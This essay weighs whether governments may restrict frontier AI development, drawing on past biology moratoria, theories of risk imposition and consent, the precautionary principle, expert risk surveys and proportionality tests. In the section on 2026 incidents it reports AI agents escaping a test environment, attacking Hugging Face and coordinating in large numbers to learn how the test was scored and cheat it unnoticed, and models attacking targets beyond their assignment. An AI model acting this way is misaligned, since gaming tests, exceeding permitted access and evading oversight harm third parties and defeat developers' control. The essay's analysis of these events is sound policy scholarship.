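Biologists have argued several times over limits on their research. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The group worried about giving bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or genes from cancer-causing viruses. The pause ended at the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. James Watson had signed the letter but opposed further limits at the conference, as did Joshua Lederberg, who feared that provisional guidelines would become law. When the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work in 1976, scientists at Harvard protested that politicians were deciding what they could study.

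At Asilomar, as with AI, the people doing the work raised the alarm about a danger nobody had observed. But the pause was voluntary, so it infringed nobody's rights. It was also short, and few of the scientists had money at stake. Most of the fears later looked exaggerated, and some of the feared products soon proved useful, such as bacteria that made human hormones. An opponent of restriction can cite this as a warning against acting on conjecture. A supporter can reply that researchers were following the rules when they learned the work was safer than they had feared, and that the rules were then relaxed.

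Many countries banned the cloning of children after scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and the bans have lasted. A statement from the International Academy of Humanism, whose signatories included Francis Crick and Richard Dawkins, objected that religious scruples should not hold back science. Robertson, who had defended the scientist's right to research, argued that some infertile couples might have a right to clone as part of their freedom to have children. Neither objection had much success, partly because cloning would have exposed the child to serious medical risks.

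Britain's 2001 law on human cloning drew a useful line between research and reproduction. Placing a cloned embryo in a woman became a crime, but regulators could still license scientists to create such embryos for research. Scientists could therefore learn nearly everything except what happens when the embryo becomes a child. A similar law for AI would allow research and prohibit the last dangerous step, but it is less clear where that step is. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies did so during testing, before any release, so a rule that applied only to release would not have stopped them.

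Gain-of-function research is closer to AI in the kind of harm it could cause. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or more transmissible in mammals, and asked scientists with other funding to pause as well. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review. Many virologists objected to the lost benefits, complaining that the pause delayed work on vaccines and surveillance. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, who had made a bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, had earlier objected on principle. In 2012 the Dutch government told him that he needed an export licence to publish the paper. He applied under protest, received the licence and then challenged the requirement in court. A court ruled against him in 2013, but a higher court set the ruling aside on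 procedural grounds two years later.

A small team can do dangerous virus research, and a leaked virus, like an escaped AI system, could harm people far from the laboratory. Nobody has a right to public money, so a government can stop funding an experiment without infringing the researcher's freedom. Private investors fund most frontier AI, so a government that wants to stop it has to prohibit it or restrict its inputs. The government then owes developers a justification that it did not owe the virologists whose funding it stopped.

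### What each restriction infringes

A safety licence mainly infringes economic liberty, and the company's rights are a strong objection only if officials can refuse a licence for reasons unrelated to safety. A compute cap mainly affects property that has little to do with anyone's personal independence. It also infringes freedom of inquiry if the threshold is low enough to stop university researchers who have no other way to do their experiments. Chip export controls restrict the freedom to sell to any buyer, which is the least important of the freedoms. Controls on publishing weights take something of value from the users and researchers who would have downloaded them.

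A research ban infringes developers' strongest rights because it applies to them as individuals and restricts thought and publication as well as machines. A worldwide halt like the one in the MIRI draft includes such a ban, so justifying the compute limits would not be enough to justify the whole halt. Supporters can't easily drop the ban, however, because better algorithms would then gradually make the compute limits ineffective.

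## Imposing risk on people who have not consented

Developers are not the only people with rights at stake. Someone who has never used a computer could die if an AI system escaped human control, and a supporter of restriction can argue on her behalf:

1. Everyone has a claim that other people not expose her to a serious risk of death without her consent or some other adequate justification.
2. Frontier AI development exposes everyone to such a risk.
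3. Hardly anyone has consented to it.
4. Developers have no other adequate justification.
5. Therefore frontier development violates people's rights, and a restriction that stops it enforces those rights.

Popular versions tend to skip the fourth premise, which is the hardest to establish.

If the argument succeeds, developers never had a right to do what the restriction forbids, so they are owed no compensation for it. The police likewise owe nothing to a man they stop from firing into a crowd, because he never had a right to fire. The hiker in Feinberg's example does owe the cabin's owner for his furniture, because the owner was doing nothing wrong.

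The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a rising drawbridge and asks the family in the back whether to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then about to release GPT-5, and points out that the driver, unlike Altman, asks the people he would put at risk. He concedes that nobody knows the probability in Altman's case and that the stakes are much larger, but thinks these differences call for even more restraint. It is doubtful that larger benefits do, since a powerful AI system might be worth far more than saving five minutes.

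Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a similar argument in international law in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They contend that the human right to life already obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of extinction, even without scientific certainty. A government that restricted developers would then be doing its duty to the people at risk. Their case depends on treating the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, and they acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precautionary principle's exact content.

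### A gun that does not go off

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and no catastrophe followed. When a release turns out to be harmless, it may seem that nobody has grounds to complain.

Martin Smith tests this idea in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) with a case of Russian roulette. A man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the neighbour never finds out, so he is neither hurt nor frightened. Smith still thinks the gunman infringed his rights. No amount of amusement could justify the act, a bystander could have used force to stop it, and the state could punish it severely.

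If the neighbour learned the next morning what had happened, the gunman would owe him an apology that he did not owe to the rest of the street. This suggests that the gunman wronged the neighbour in particular, unlike a man who burns a great painting that he owns, who may act wrongly without wronging anybody in particular. The philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on someone reduces his autonomy by taking away safe options, even if he comes through unharmed. The gunman took away the neighbour's option of sleeping safely in his own bed. AI would be an extreme case because, if a loss of control would kill everyone, there would be nowhere safe to move to, whereas a man who fears traffic can live far from a road.

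Whether an act imposes a risk also depends on what we mean by risk. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström recounts that three of them studied the question and thought it very unlikely, though their report called further work "highly desirable". We now know that it could not have happened, so if risk depends only on how the world really is, the physicists did not expose anyone to this risk. Smith thinks risk depends on the evidence available when people act, in which case they risked every life on the planet. The evidential view is more useful for AI, because nobody can act on facts that nobody has discovered. It also implies that a company that has tested its system thoroughly imposes less risk than one that built an identical system and did not test it.

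### The paralysis problem

A right against risk is hard to state because nearly everything people do endangers somebody. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how slight a probability of harm would violate someone's rights. Hansson's entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a person's right not to be killed included a right against any increase in her chance of dying, nobody would be allowed to drive in the town where she lives. Such a strict right would forbid almost every action, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. Smith gives the example of making toast, which carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills the man next door.

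The blogger Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends AI development by noting that everyday acts also risk other people's deaths. We might run someone over on the way to work or give someone flu by talking to him. Decker is right that imposing a risk of death therefore doesn't settle the argument by itself. He adds that anyone who argues about the numbers has accepted consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, but this doesn't follow. A believer in rights can hold that a one-in-six chance of death violates a right and a one-in-a-billion chance does not, without agreeing that enough pleasure for other people would make the one-in-six chance acceptable.

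In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Thomson distinguished a right against any risk of harm from a right against high risks only. The second would permit making toast and forbid Russian roulette, but a gunman can keep the risk he imposes below any threshold for high risk. In Smith's example, the threshold is 1 in 500,000, and the gunman picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance of killing the sleeper is then 1 in 600,000, yet a bystander may surely still stop him by force.

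A threshold also gives people an incentive to spread a danger across more people. In an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming his one neighbour, or in a river, with a 1 in a million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the risks are independent, the river gives about a 63% chance of harming at least one person. The river is clearly the worse choice, but each person's risk may be too low to count.

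With AI, the danger may also come from many developers at once. If 100 projects each added a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, each would be under a limit of 1 in 1,000, but together they would expose everyone to a risk of about 1%. Häggström raises the same problem about successive models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, a figure he calls his Faust parameter. If each new model carried that risk separately, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be slightly less than half. A threshold therefore makes sense only for AI development as a whole, and somebody would have to divide the permitted risk among the developers.

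McCarthy gives up the threshold. He holds that any imposed risk, however small, infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can make the infringement permissible. This gives the right answer about the river, where the dumping infringes a million people's rights instead of one. But it implies that making toast infringes the neighbours' rights too, and a right that someone's wish for toast can override is a weak one. McCarthy follows Thomson in saying that roulette is much worse because only the gunman intends to impose a risk. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken and who plays low-risk roulette on his neighbour in return for toast. The man wants only the toast, but that hardly excuses him. A developer who wants only the cures, or the profits, can't use her intentions as an excuse either.

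Smith's own solution uses a second meaning of risk. He calls a harm a normal outcome of an act if it would need no special explanation. In Russian roulette, the bullet has to be in some chamber, so a death needs no special explanation, however many revolvers there are. A death from making toast would need one, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith proposes that we have a right against acts that would harm us as a fairly normal outcome.

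Smith does not discuss AI, but his distinction closely fits the disagreement about it. Häggström believes that a superintelligence may well develop its own goals unless people manage to align it with human values, so a disaster would need little explanation. Someone who expects AI to behave like earlier technologies thinks extinction would require a long run of separate failures, as the death in the toast example does. On Smith's account, the two could agree about the probability of disaster and still disagree about whether developers are infringing anyone's rights.

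Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, thinks the problem of paralysis looks fatal for a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold. This seems too pessimistic, because we can know that a risk is above the threshold without knowing exactly where the threshold is. Nobody can say exactly how fast is too fast on a country road, but 150 miles an hour is too fast. If the danger from frontier AI is anywhere near the 10% that some researchers estimate, it is above any threshold low enough for the right to serve a purpose.

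Even then, the right would not count against every developer. A university laboratory with 20 advanced chips would exceed the MIRI draft's limit but probably add almost nothing to the risk of extinction. Restricting it may still be justified, but that would override the laboratory's rights without enforcing anyone else's. The laboratory, like the owner of the cabin, may therefore have a claim to compensation.

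### Fair exchanges of risk

Hansson has a good explanation of why drivers don't need the consent of everyone they pass. He starts from a right that other people not endanger one's health or property. The exemption problem, as he calls it, is to decide when something overrides that right. Part of his solution is that people can exchange risks, as you and I do when we let each other drive despite the danger because we both gain from the arrangement. More generally, he thinks people may expose someone to a risk when they do so within a fair system of shared risks from which she benefits too.

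AI development does not easily fit this model. A handful of companies can endanger 8 billion people, almost none of whom could endanger anyone in a similar way. Hansson allows people to exchange different kinds of risks and benefits, so AI could qualify if the people it endangers gained enough from it. A farmer in Malawi, for example, might get cheaper medicine. But the gain would have to be worth the risk to her, and nothing currently ensures that she would receive it.

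The comparison with driving is also of limited help to developers, because if building frontier AI is like driving, they should expect to need a licence. Drivers must pass a test, carry insurance and obey speed limits, and those rules are much of what makes it fair for them to endanger pedestrians.

Drivers carry insurance because some of them will hurt people. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* observes that people often treat compensation as necessary to justify useful but risky activities. Money is a poor remedy for a death on the road, but it can at least support the family. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive it. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes a principle that would make it wrong to risk damage that people could not realistically repair. If we applied this principle to every individual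 death, it would forbid driving. It is more plausible as a limit on risks to a whole society, which would still allow driving because societies recover from road accidents.

### Actual and hypothetical consent

The premise that hardly anyone has consented is true. People who accept a chatbot's terms of service don't agree to a risk of extinction, and they can't agree to it for their neighbours. Continuing to live on Earth does not count as consent either. David Hume argued similarly in 1748 that people don't consent to a government just by staying in its territory, any more than someone carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

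Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, so one resident could keep all cars out of her town. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, concedes that requiring every person on Earth to consent to superintelligence would amount to a blanket prohibition. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A vote might be a fair way to decide, but the minority would still not have consented. As Hansson argued in work that Häggström quotes, anything less than a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". The lack of unanimous consent therefore can't by itself make AI development wrong, since it would make railways wrong too.

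Some philosophers replace actual consent with hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if asked. Decker believes that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström thinks that if you asked ordinary people what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept to live to 1,000, most would think you were out of your mind. Both claims are guesses, and Decker's also makes the bargain look better than it is, because it offers immortality itself, whereas a developer can offer only a chance of it.

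A deeper problem with relying on what people would say is that, as Ronald Dworkin remarked, a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A surgeon may rely on hypothetical consent when a patient arrives unconscious, because the surgeon can't ask her and is acting for her good. That justification doesn't extend to the people whom AI might kill, because somebody could ask them.

Contract theorists avoid guessing about real people by imagining people who choose without knowing their own place in society, but they disagree about what those people would choose. John Harsanyi thought they would choose the society with the highest expected well-being, which might favour a gamble on AI if the benefits were large enough. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, which suggests much more caution. Hansson doubts that either version helps with real dangers, because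 not knowing whether you will be rich or poor is very different from not knowing whether a machine will kill you.

### A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone

Suppose an AI project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people and would otherwise harm no one. The expected number of deaths is 8 million, about the population of New York City, but each person's risk is only 0.1%. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial dangers, puts the background risk of death at roughly 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. By that measure, the project would add about as much risk to each person as five weeks of ordinary life.

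HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives official limits for comparison. An activity that benefits society as a whole may expose any member of the public to at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000, and HSE regards one in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups. HSE also proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

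HSE offers these figures as guidelines, and the limit for large accidents applies directly only to major industrial sites, so extending it to AI is just an illustration. One simple extension reduces the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. Fifty deaths every 5,000 years averages 0.01 deaths a year, and at that rate the limit would allow an accident that kills 8 billion people only once in 800 billion years.

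| Test | Annual limit | Whole risk falls in one year | Risk spread evenly over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of any one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times the limit | At the limit |
| Accident killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 5 times the limit | Half the limit |
| Same test, scaled to 8 billion deaths | 1 in 800 billion | 800 million times the limit | 80 million times the limit |

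If the risk were spread over ten years, the project would only just meet the limit for individuals, and HSE would still require the developer to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. The project would far exceed anything a regulator could permit under the scaled test. HSE also says that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely.

The results differ so much because the limit for individuals ignores how many people are exposed. Moral theories divide in the same way. On a theory that adds up harm, the relevant figure is 8 million expected deaths. Under contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed, whether an act is permissible depends on whether anyone could reasonably object to the principle behind it, and people's complaints are usually compared one at a time. Ex ante contractualists discount each complaint by the probability of harm at the time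 of the act, so the strongest complaint here is about a 0.1% chance of death, and it would be equally strong if the project endangered a single village. Ex post contractualists consider the complaints people would have once the harm had happened. In *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018), Holm defends this view as tenable but acknowledges that it seems to forbid many useful activities, because almost anything done on a large scale will eventually kill someone.

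Adding up harm also has problems. Hansson compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing 100 people to a 1% chance each. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so a theory that minimises them must endanger the one person, which most people would find unfair. Comparing individual complaints gives a better answer in this case but a worse one for extinction, because a 0.1% risk to each of 8 billion people surely matters more than the same risk to one person.

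A contractualist can narrow the gap by counting more of what each person stands to lose. The father in Häggström's taxi does not think only about his own 1% chance of dying, because the same crash would kill his family. Likewise, each person exposed to a risk of extinction could lose her children and everything she hoped would outlast her, as well as her own life, so she has a stronger complaint than she would about an ordinary 0.1% risk of death. But a contractualist who refuses to add people's losses together still can't arrive at a total of 8 million deaths.

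### The people who want the benefits

Developers can reasonably reply that nobody asked patients with incurable diseases whether a government should delay the technology that might save them. If exposing people to AI without their consent is wrong, it is unclear why depriving them of it without their consent is any better.

If both building AI and forbidding it required everyone's consent, nobody could permissibly do either. Consent can't settle the dispute without a baseline, a starting point that one side has to justify departing from. Supporters of restriction usually start from a world in which developers build nothing more, so they think imposing the risk requires consent. Their opponents start from a world in which governments don't interfere, so they think restricting developers requires it.

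Some opponents add that the future without AI is worse than it looks. Decker points out that everyone alive will die anyway. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares a pause on AI to a pause on electricity in 1880, because AI may eventually drive most other innovation. If we expected that progress to continue, a pause would seem to take away something we were going to have.

But expectations are a poor way to choose a baseline. A village downstream from an old factory may expect polluted water every year and still have a complaint about it. A better baseline is what people have a right to. Most people think they have a right not to be killed by others, and few think they have a right to every invention that someone else might have made, whatever the danger to third parties. On this view, the refusals are not symmetrical. A passenger in the taxi who badly needs to reach a hospital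 can accept the risk of jumping the bridge only for herself. Häggström complains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom ignores consent when he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

A government that stops researchers from treating willing patients is closer to someone who holds back a lifeguard than to someone who fails to rescue a swimmer. Supporters of restriction therefore overstate the asymmetry when they say, as they sometimes do, that a pause would only let people die, whereas AI might kill them. Whether it is wrong to stop a rescue depends on what the rescue would do to other people. Philippa Foot described rescuers hurrying to save five people whom they could reach only by driving over a man trapped on the road. They may not do it, and a bystander could rightly stop them. But an ambulance speeding through a town also puts pedestrians in some danger,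 and it would be outrageous to stop it for that reason. If frontier AI were about as dangerous as an ambulance, developers would need no special consent, and the patients would have a stronger complaint than the people put at risk.

Druzin and colleagues' argument from the right to life also weakens the asymmetry. If states must protect life as well as avoid taking it, people dying of disease can appeal to the same duty. A government would then have to compare the deaths a restriction might prevent with those it might cause, instead of simply siding with the people who refused the risk.

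Enforcing a restriction can also put people in physical danger. If the members of a treaty bombed a data centre in a country that had never joined, people living nearby could object that they had been put at risk without their consent, which is the same complaint the treaty's supporters make against developers.

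## How much evidence a restriction needs, and how far it may go

If a government orders a developer to stop, she can reply that she has harmed nobody and probably never will. States don't usually act against people for what they might do. For example, they let cooks keep knives even though some knife owners commit murder. According to this objection, restricting AI developers treats them as guilty of a disaster that has only been predicted.

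### Punishment and prevention

The objection is right that punishment requires proof of wrongdoing, because punishing someone condemns her. But many laws restrict people without condemning them. Speed limits apply to careful drivers, and a quarantine can confine a traveller who merely sat near a sick passenger. Officials don't have to show that either is guilty, because they are trying to prevent harm rather than assign blame. A developer who defied a licensing law might be punished, but only for breaking that law, so prosecutors would not need to show that her model would have killed anyone.

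A total ban is harder to classify as regulation or punishment. Regulators usually tell people how they may do something, whereas a ban stops everyone from doing it. But governments banned leaded petrol without accusing its makers of a crime, so a ban is not a punishment just because it is total. An indefinite halt differs from ordinary regulation mainly in that a developer can do nothing to escape it. A traveller can leave quarantine when a test shows that she isn't infectious, and a company can get a licence by showing that its project is safe. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, a company that had solved the safety problem would still have to wait until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the public approved. Because this is a heavier burden than a licensing requirement, it needs stronger evidence.

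The philosopher Max More's manifesto *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) compares precaution to a preliminary injunction, an order that stops someone's activity before a trial. More objects that precaution has the same effect without a court, a burden of proof or anyone to take responsibility for the harm it causes. A well-designed law could meet most of this objection. A tribunal could hear the evidence and review it at intervals. American courts commonly require the winner of a preliminary injunction to put up money in case the order was a mistake, and a government could set aside a similar fund for the laboratories it closes.

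### Who has to prove what

The phrase "burden of proof" conflates who must produce the evidence with how convincing it must be. What the evidence must prove also matters. Supporters of restriction can't prove that AI will cause a catastrophe, but they only need to show a serious risk of one, which could exist even if no catastrophe ever happened.

The best-known rule for such cases is the precautionary principle. The law professor Sunstein (2003) arranges its many versions from weak to strong in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. In the weak form, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for inaction. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, states facing serious or irreversible environmental damage should not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to the weak form.

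The strong form requires governments to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Strong versions often put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The strictest version in Richard Stewart's classification, which Sunstein reproduces, prohibits any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters show that it presents "no appreciable risk".

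The weak form permits a superintelligence ban but doesn't require one, because a government would still have to decide whether a ban would do more good than harm. The strong form seems to require a ban, since nobody can currently show that superintelligence presents no appreciable risk. The Statement on Superintelligence is close to Stewart's strictest version.

Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precautions. Both regulating and doing nothing create risks, so a government that must avoid every possible risk has no permissible option. A ban on superintelligence would leave people exposed to pandemics and wars that a safe superintelligence might have prevented. If developers must prove that their systems won't lead to disaster, governments should have to prove the same about the ban, and neither can. Sunstein thinks people overlook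 this because they dislike losses more than they value equal gains, assume that nature is benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. An attack by rogue AI agents, for example, is easier to picture than the loss of a medicine nobody has invented.

Sachs (2011) defends the strong form in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, arguing that shifting the burden makes it clear to firms that they must research the risks of what they do. Rupert Read, a philosopher featured in the University of East Anglia's *Are some risks just too big to take?*, likewise puts the burden on anyone who advocates an action that could cause widespread harm. They have a good case that developers should produce the evidence, since developers have the models, the training records and the staff. But a government can require this research without accepting that a ban is justified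 whenever safety is unproven.

More's proactionary principle puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology, because the freedom to innovate is so valuable. They must count the opportunities lost as fully as the harms avoided. They should deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, and consider a restriction only if the possible harm has both significant probability and severity.

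More's rule about proven threats would make superintelligence a low priority, but his principle doesn't rule out a ban. Extinction is severe enough to justify one, so the case depends on whether its probability is significant. He also gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, which helps supporters of a ban. His confidence that people learn by acting is less persuasive here, because engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes, and a loss of control might leave nobody alive to study it.

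On AI, then, a moderate believer in precaution and a careful reader of More would ask much the same questions: how likely the catastrophe is and what would be lost by preventing it. They disagree when the evidence is weak. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, observe that how much knowledge people demand before acting tends to depend on their position. A corporation that gets the profits but suffers only part of the damage will prefer to go ahead. So neither developers nor their opponents should set the standard of evidence alone.

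Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify requiring companies to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. This seems better than giving either side a permanent advantage, but it means judging how strong the evidence on AI is.

### Expert estimates

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists older individual estimates of the chance of AI "doom", with the computer scientists Yann LeCun at under 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, and warns that people mean different things by the word. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business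 Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Surveys at least ask many people the same question. The research group AI Impacts asks researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. AI Impacts collected a new round of answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. These figures cover disempowerment as well as extinction, so someone who expected people to live on comfortably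 under the control of machines could give a high figure without expecting anybody to die.

Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and employees of frontier companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts answers critics who say that too few people saw each question by pointing out that it assigned questions at random. Random assignment makes those who answered a question representative of all the respondents, but not of the 90% who never replied. The effect of wording is a bigger worry. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. If a change of wording can move a forecast by 56 years, the extinction figures are probably imprecise too.

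O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise the AI Impacts question for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. In mid-2024 they surveyed 4,260 researchers and instead asked what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use. In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. These answers suggest that the field is not in a panic, but they don't refute the 10% median, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about something more likely and more immediate.

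The newest probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed its panel in May and June 2026 about AI-related catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. The question includes catastrophes far short of extinction but excludes a takeover in which few people die, so the panel's 10% does not confirm AI Impacts' 10%.

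Estimates are higher for less severe harms. The same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050. In a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years unless developers add safeguards, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Campaigners on both sides can choose a figure that suits them by leaving out which event it refers to.

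Surveys that ask what people want are poor evidence of how dangerous AI is, because the answers combine a view of the danger with a view of how much danger is acceptable. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes one in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In another, reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, supported the second survey.

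All this is enough to reject a confident claim that the risk is negligible, but not to tell a 10% risk from a 1% risk. That difference matters because some restrictions would be justified at 10% but not at 1%.

### The incidents of 2026

The panel finished its forecasts before the year's most striking evidence appeared. In July, the OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and how to cheat it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that the OpenAI researchers running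 the test did not know this was happening.

Anthropic soon disclosed similar episodes, in which its models had broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that, in a simulation, an unreleased OpenAI model with some safeguards switched off attacked targets outside its assignment.

These incidents show that AI agents can do serious things nobody asked for, that many of them can cooperate in doing so, and that a leading company's controls can fail without its staff noticing. But the agents at Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test. Nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that they wanted to harm people or hold on to power, and people found out and stopped them. An argument from these incidents to human extinction must also assume that future systems will be far more capable, that they will resist correction,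 and that nobody will be able to stop them.

How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely they were if AI is heading for a loss of control than if it isn't. Suppose they were three times as likely. Someone who began by putting the chance of a loss of control at 1% had odds of 1 to 99, which become 3 to 99, or about 3%. Someone who began at 10% moves to 25%. A sceptic may answer that ordinary faulty software would have produced the same incidents, so they were equally likely either way and her estimate should not change. There is no agreed way to settle the ratio, so the same event can strengthen one person's case for a ban and leave another person unconvinced.

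The incidents are much better evidence about developers' controls than about the risk of extinction. They give a strong reason to let outsiders check those controls and a weaker reason to stop development altogether. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity because they expected earlier warnings to lead to protective laws. The Hugging Face incident was such a warning, so their optimism now depends on how governments respond.

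### Necessity and proportionality

A restriction is necessary if no less restrictive measure would achieve the same protection, and proportionate if the harm it does is not excessive relative to the harm it prevents. A justified restriction has to be both. Abolishing cars may be the only way to prevent every road death, but it would be disproportionate. Closing a dangerous road might be proportionate, but it would be unnecessary if a new crash barrier would save as many lives.

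Read literally, the necessity test rules out a severe measure only if a milder one would protect equally well. A halt passes this test too easily, because it will nearly always prevent slightly more danger than a licence. Supporters of a halt should therefore apply proportionality to the difference. They should compare the halt with the best milder measure, since comparing it with doing nothing makes it look better than it is, and show that the extra protection is worth the extra burden.

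Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, use similar conditions for limiting what AI can do in the hands of criminals or repressive governments. They think restrictions on capabilities are warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. A poorly targeted restriction can prevent more good use than misuse. After misuse, governments can also limit the damage and punish whoever caused it. They couldn't do either after a permanent loss of control, so early restrictions are easier to justify against that harm.

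**Independent audits** pass both tests fairly easily. They take staff time and require a company to give up some secrecy, but they don't stop it from building anything. After Hugging Face, it is hard to believe that More's alternatives to restricting a technology, which include industry standards, self-regulation and transparency, are enough without compulsory audits, because a company can't report what its own staff haven't noticed. Even at a 1% risk of catastrophe, the burden of audits would be small by comparison. Their weakness is that an auditor who finds something alarming may have no power to stop it.

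**A licence before large training runs** supplies that power. It is necessary if audits would not lead companies to stop when they should, and commercial pressure is a good reason to doubt that audits would. Whether it is proportionate depends on where officials set the threshold and how long they take to decide. A few months' delay for a handful of companies is a modest burden compared with a risk of several per cent, but the same procedure would be excessive for a university group whose model could not endanger anyone. If nobody knew how to write a convincing safety case, a licence requirement would have much the same effect as a halt, but it would be fairer because a developer who found a way to show that her system was safe could proceed.

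**An indefinite halt** is the hardest restriction to justify. It is necessary only if licensing would leave a substantial danger, perhaps because regulators can't tell safe projects from dangerous ones. If the chance of catastrophe is 95%, as Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates, regulators would need to be almost infallible, and a halt looks proportionate. If the chance is 1%, a decent licensing system would probably remove most of the danger, and a halt would impose a large burden to remove the rest. A halt can also undermine its own purpose. Carlsmith thinks the main reason to delay AI development is to do safety research on actual AI systems, and a ban strict enough to prevent that research would have to stay in place longer before anyone could safely lift it.

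### Probability, time and alternatives

A restriction that is proportionate for two years may not be for twenty. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%, and an average person's yearly risk of death at about 0.75%. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk people face while they wait, which is between 0.1 and 1 percentage points depending on which danger we count. He thinks that is quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

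Suppose the risk from building superintelligence now is 10%, and research during a halt reduces it quickly at first and then more slowly. The table compares this with a risk that starts at 1% and falls at the same relative speed. The figures are invented to show the method.

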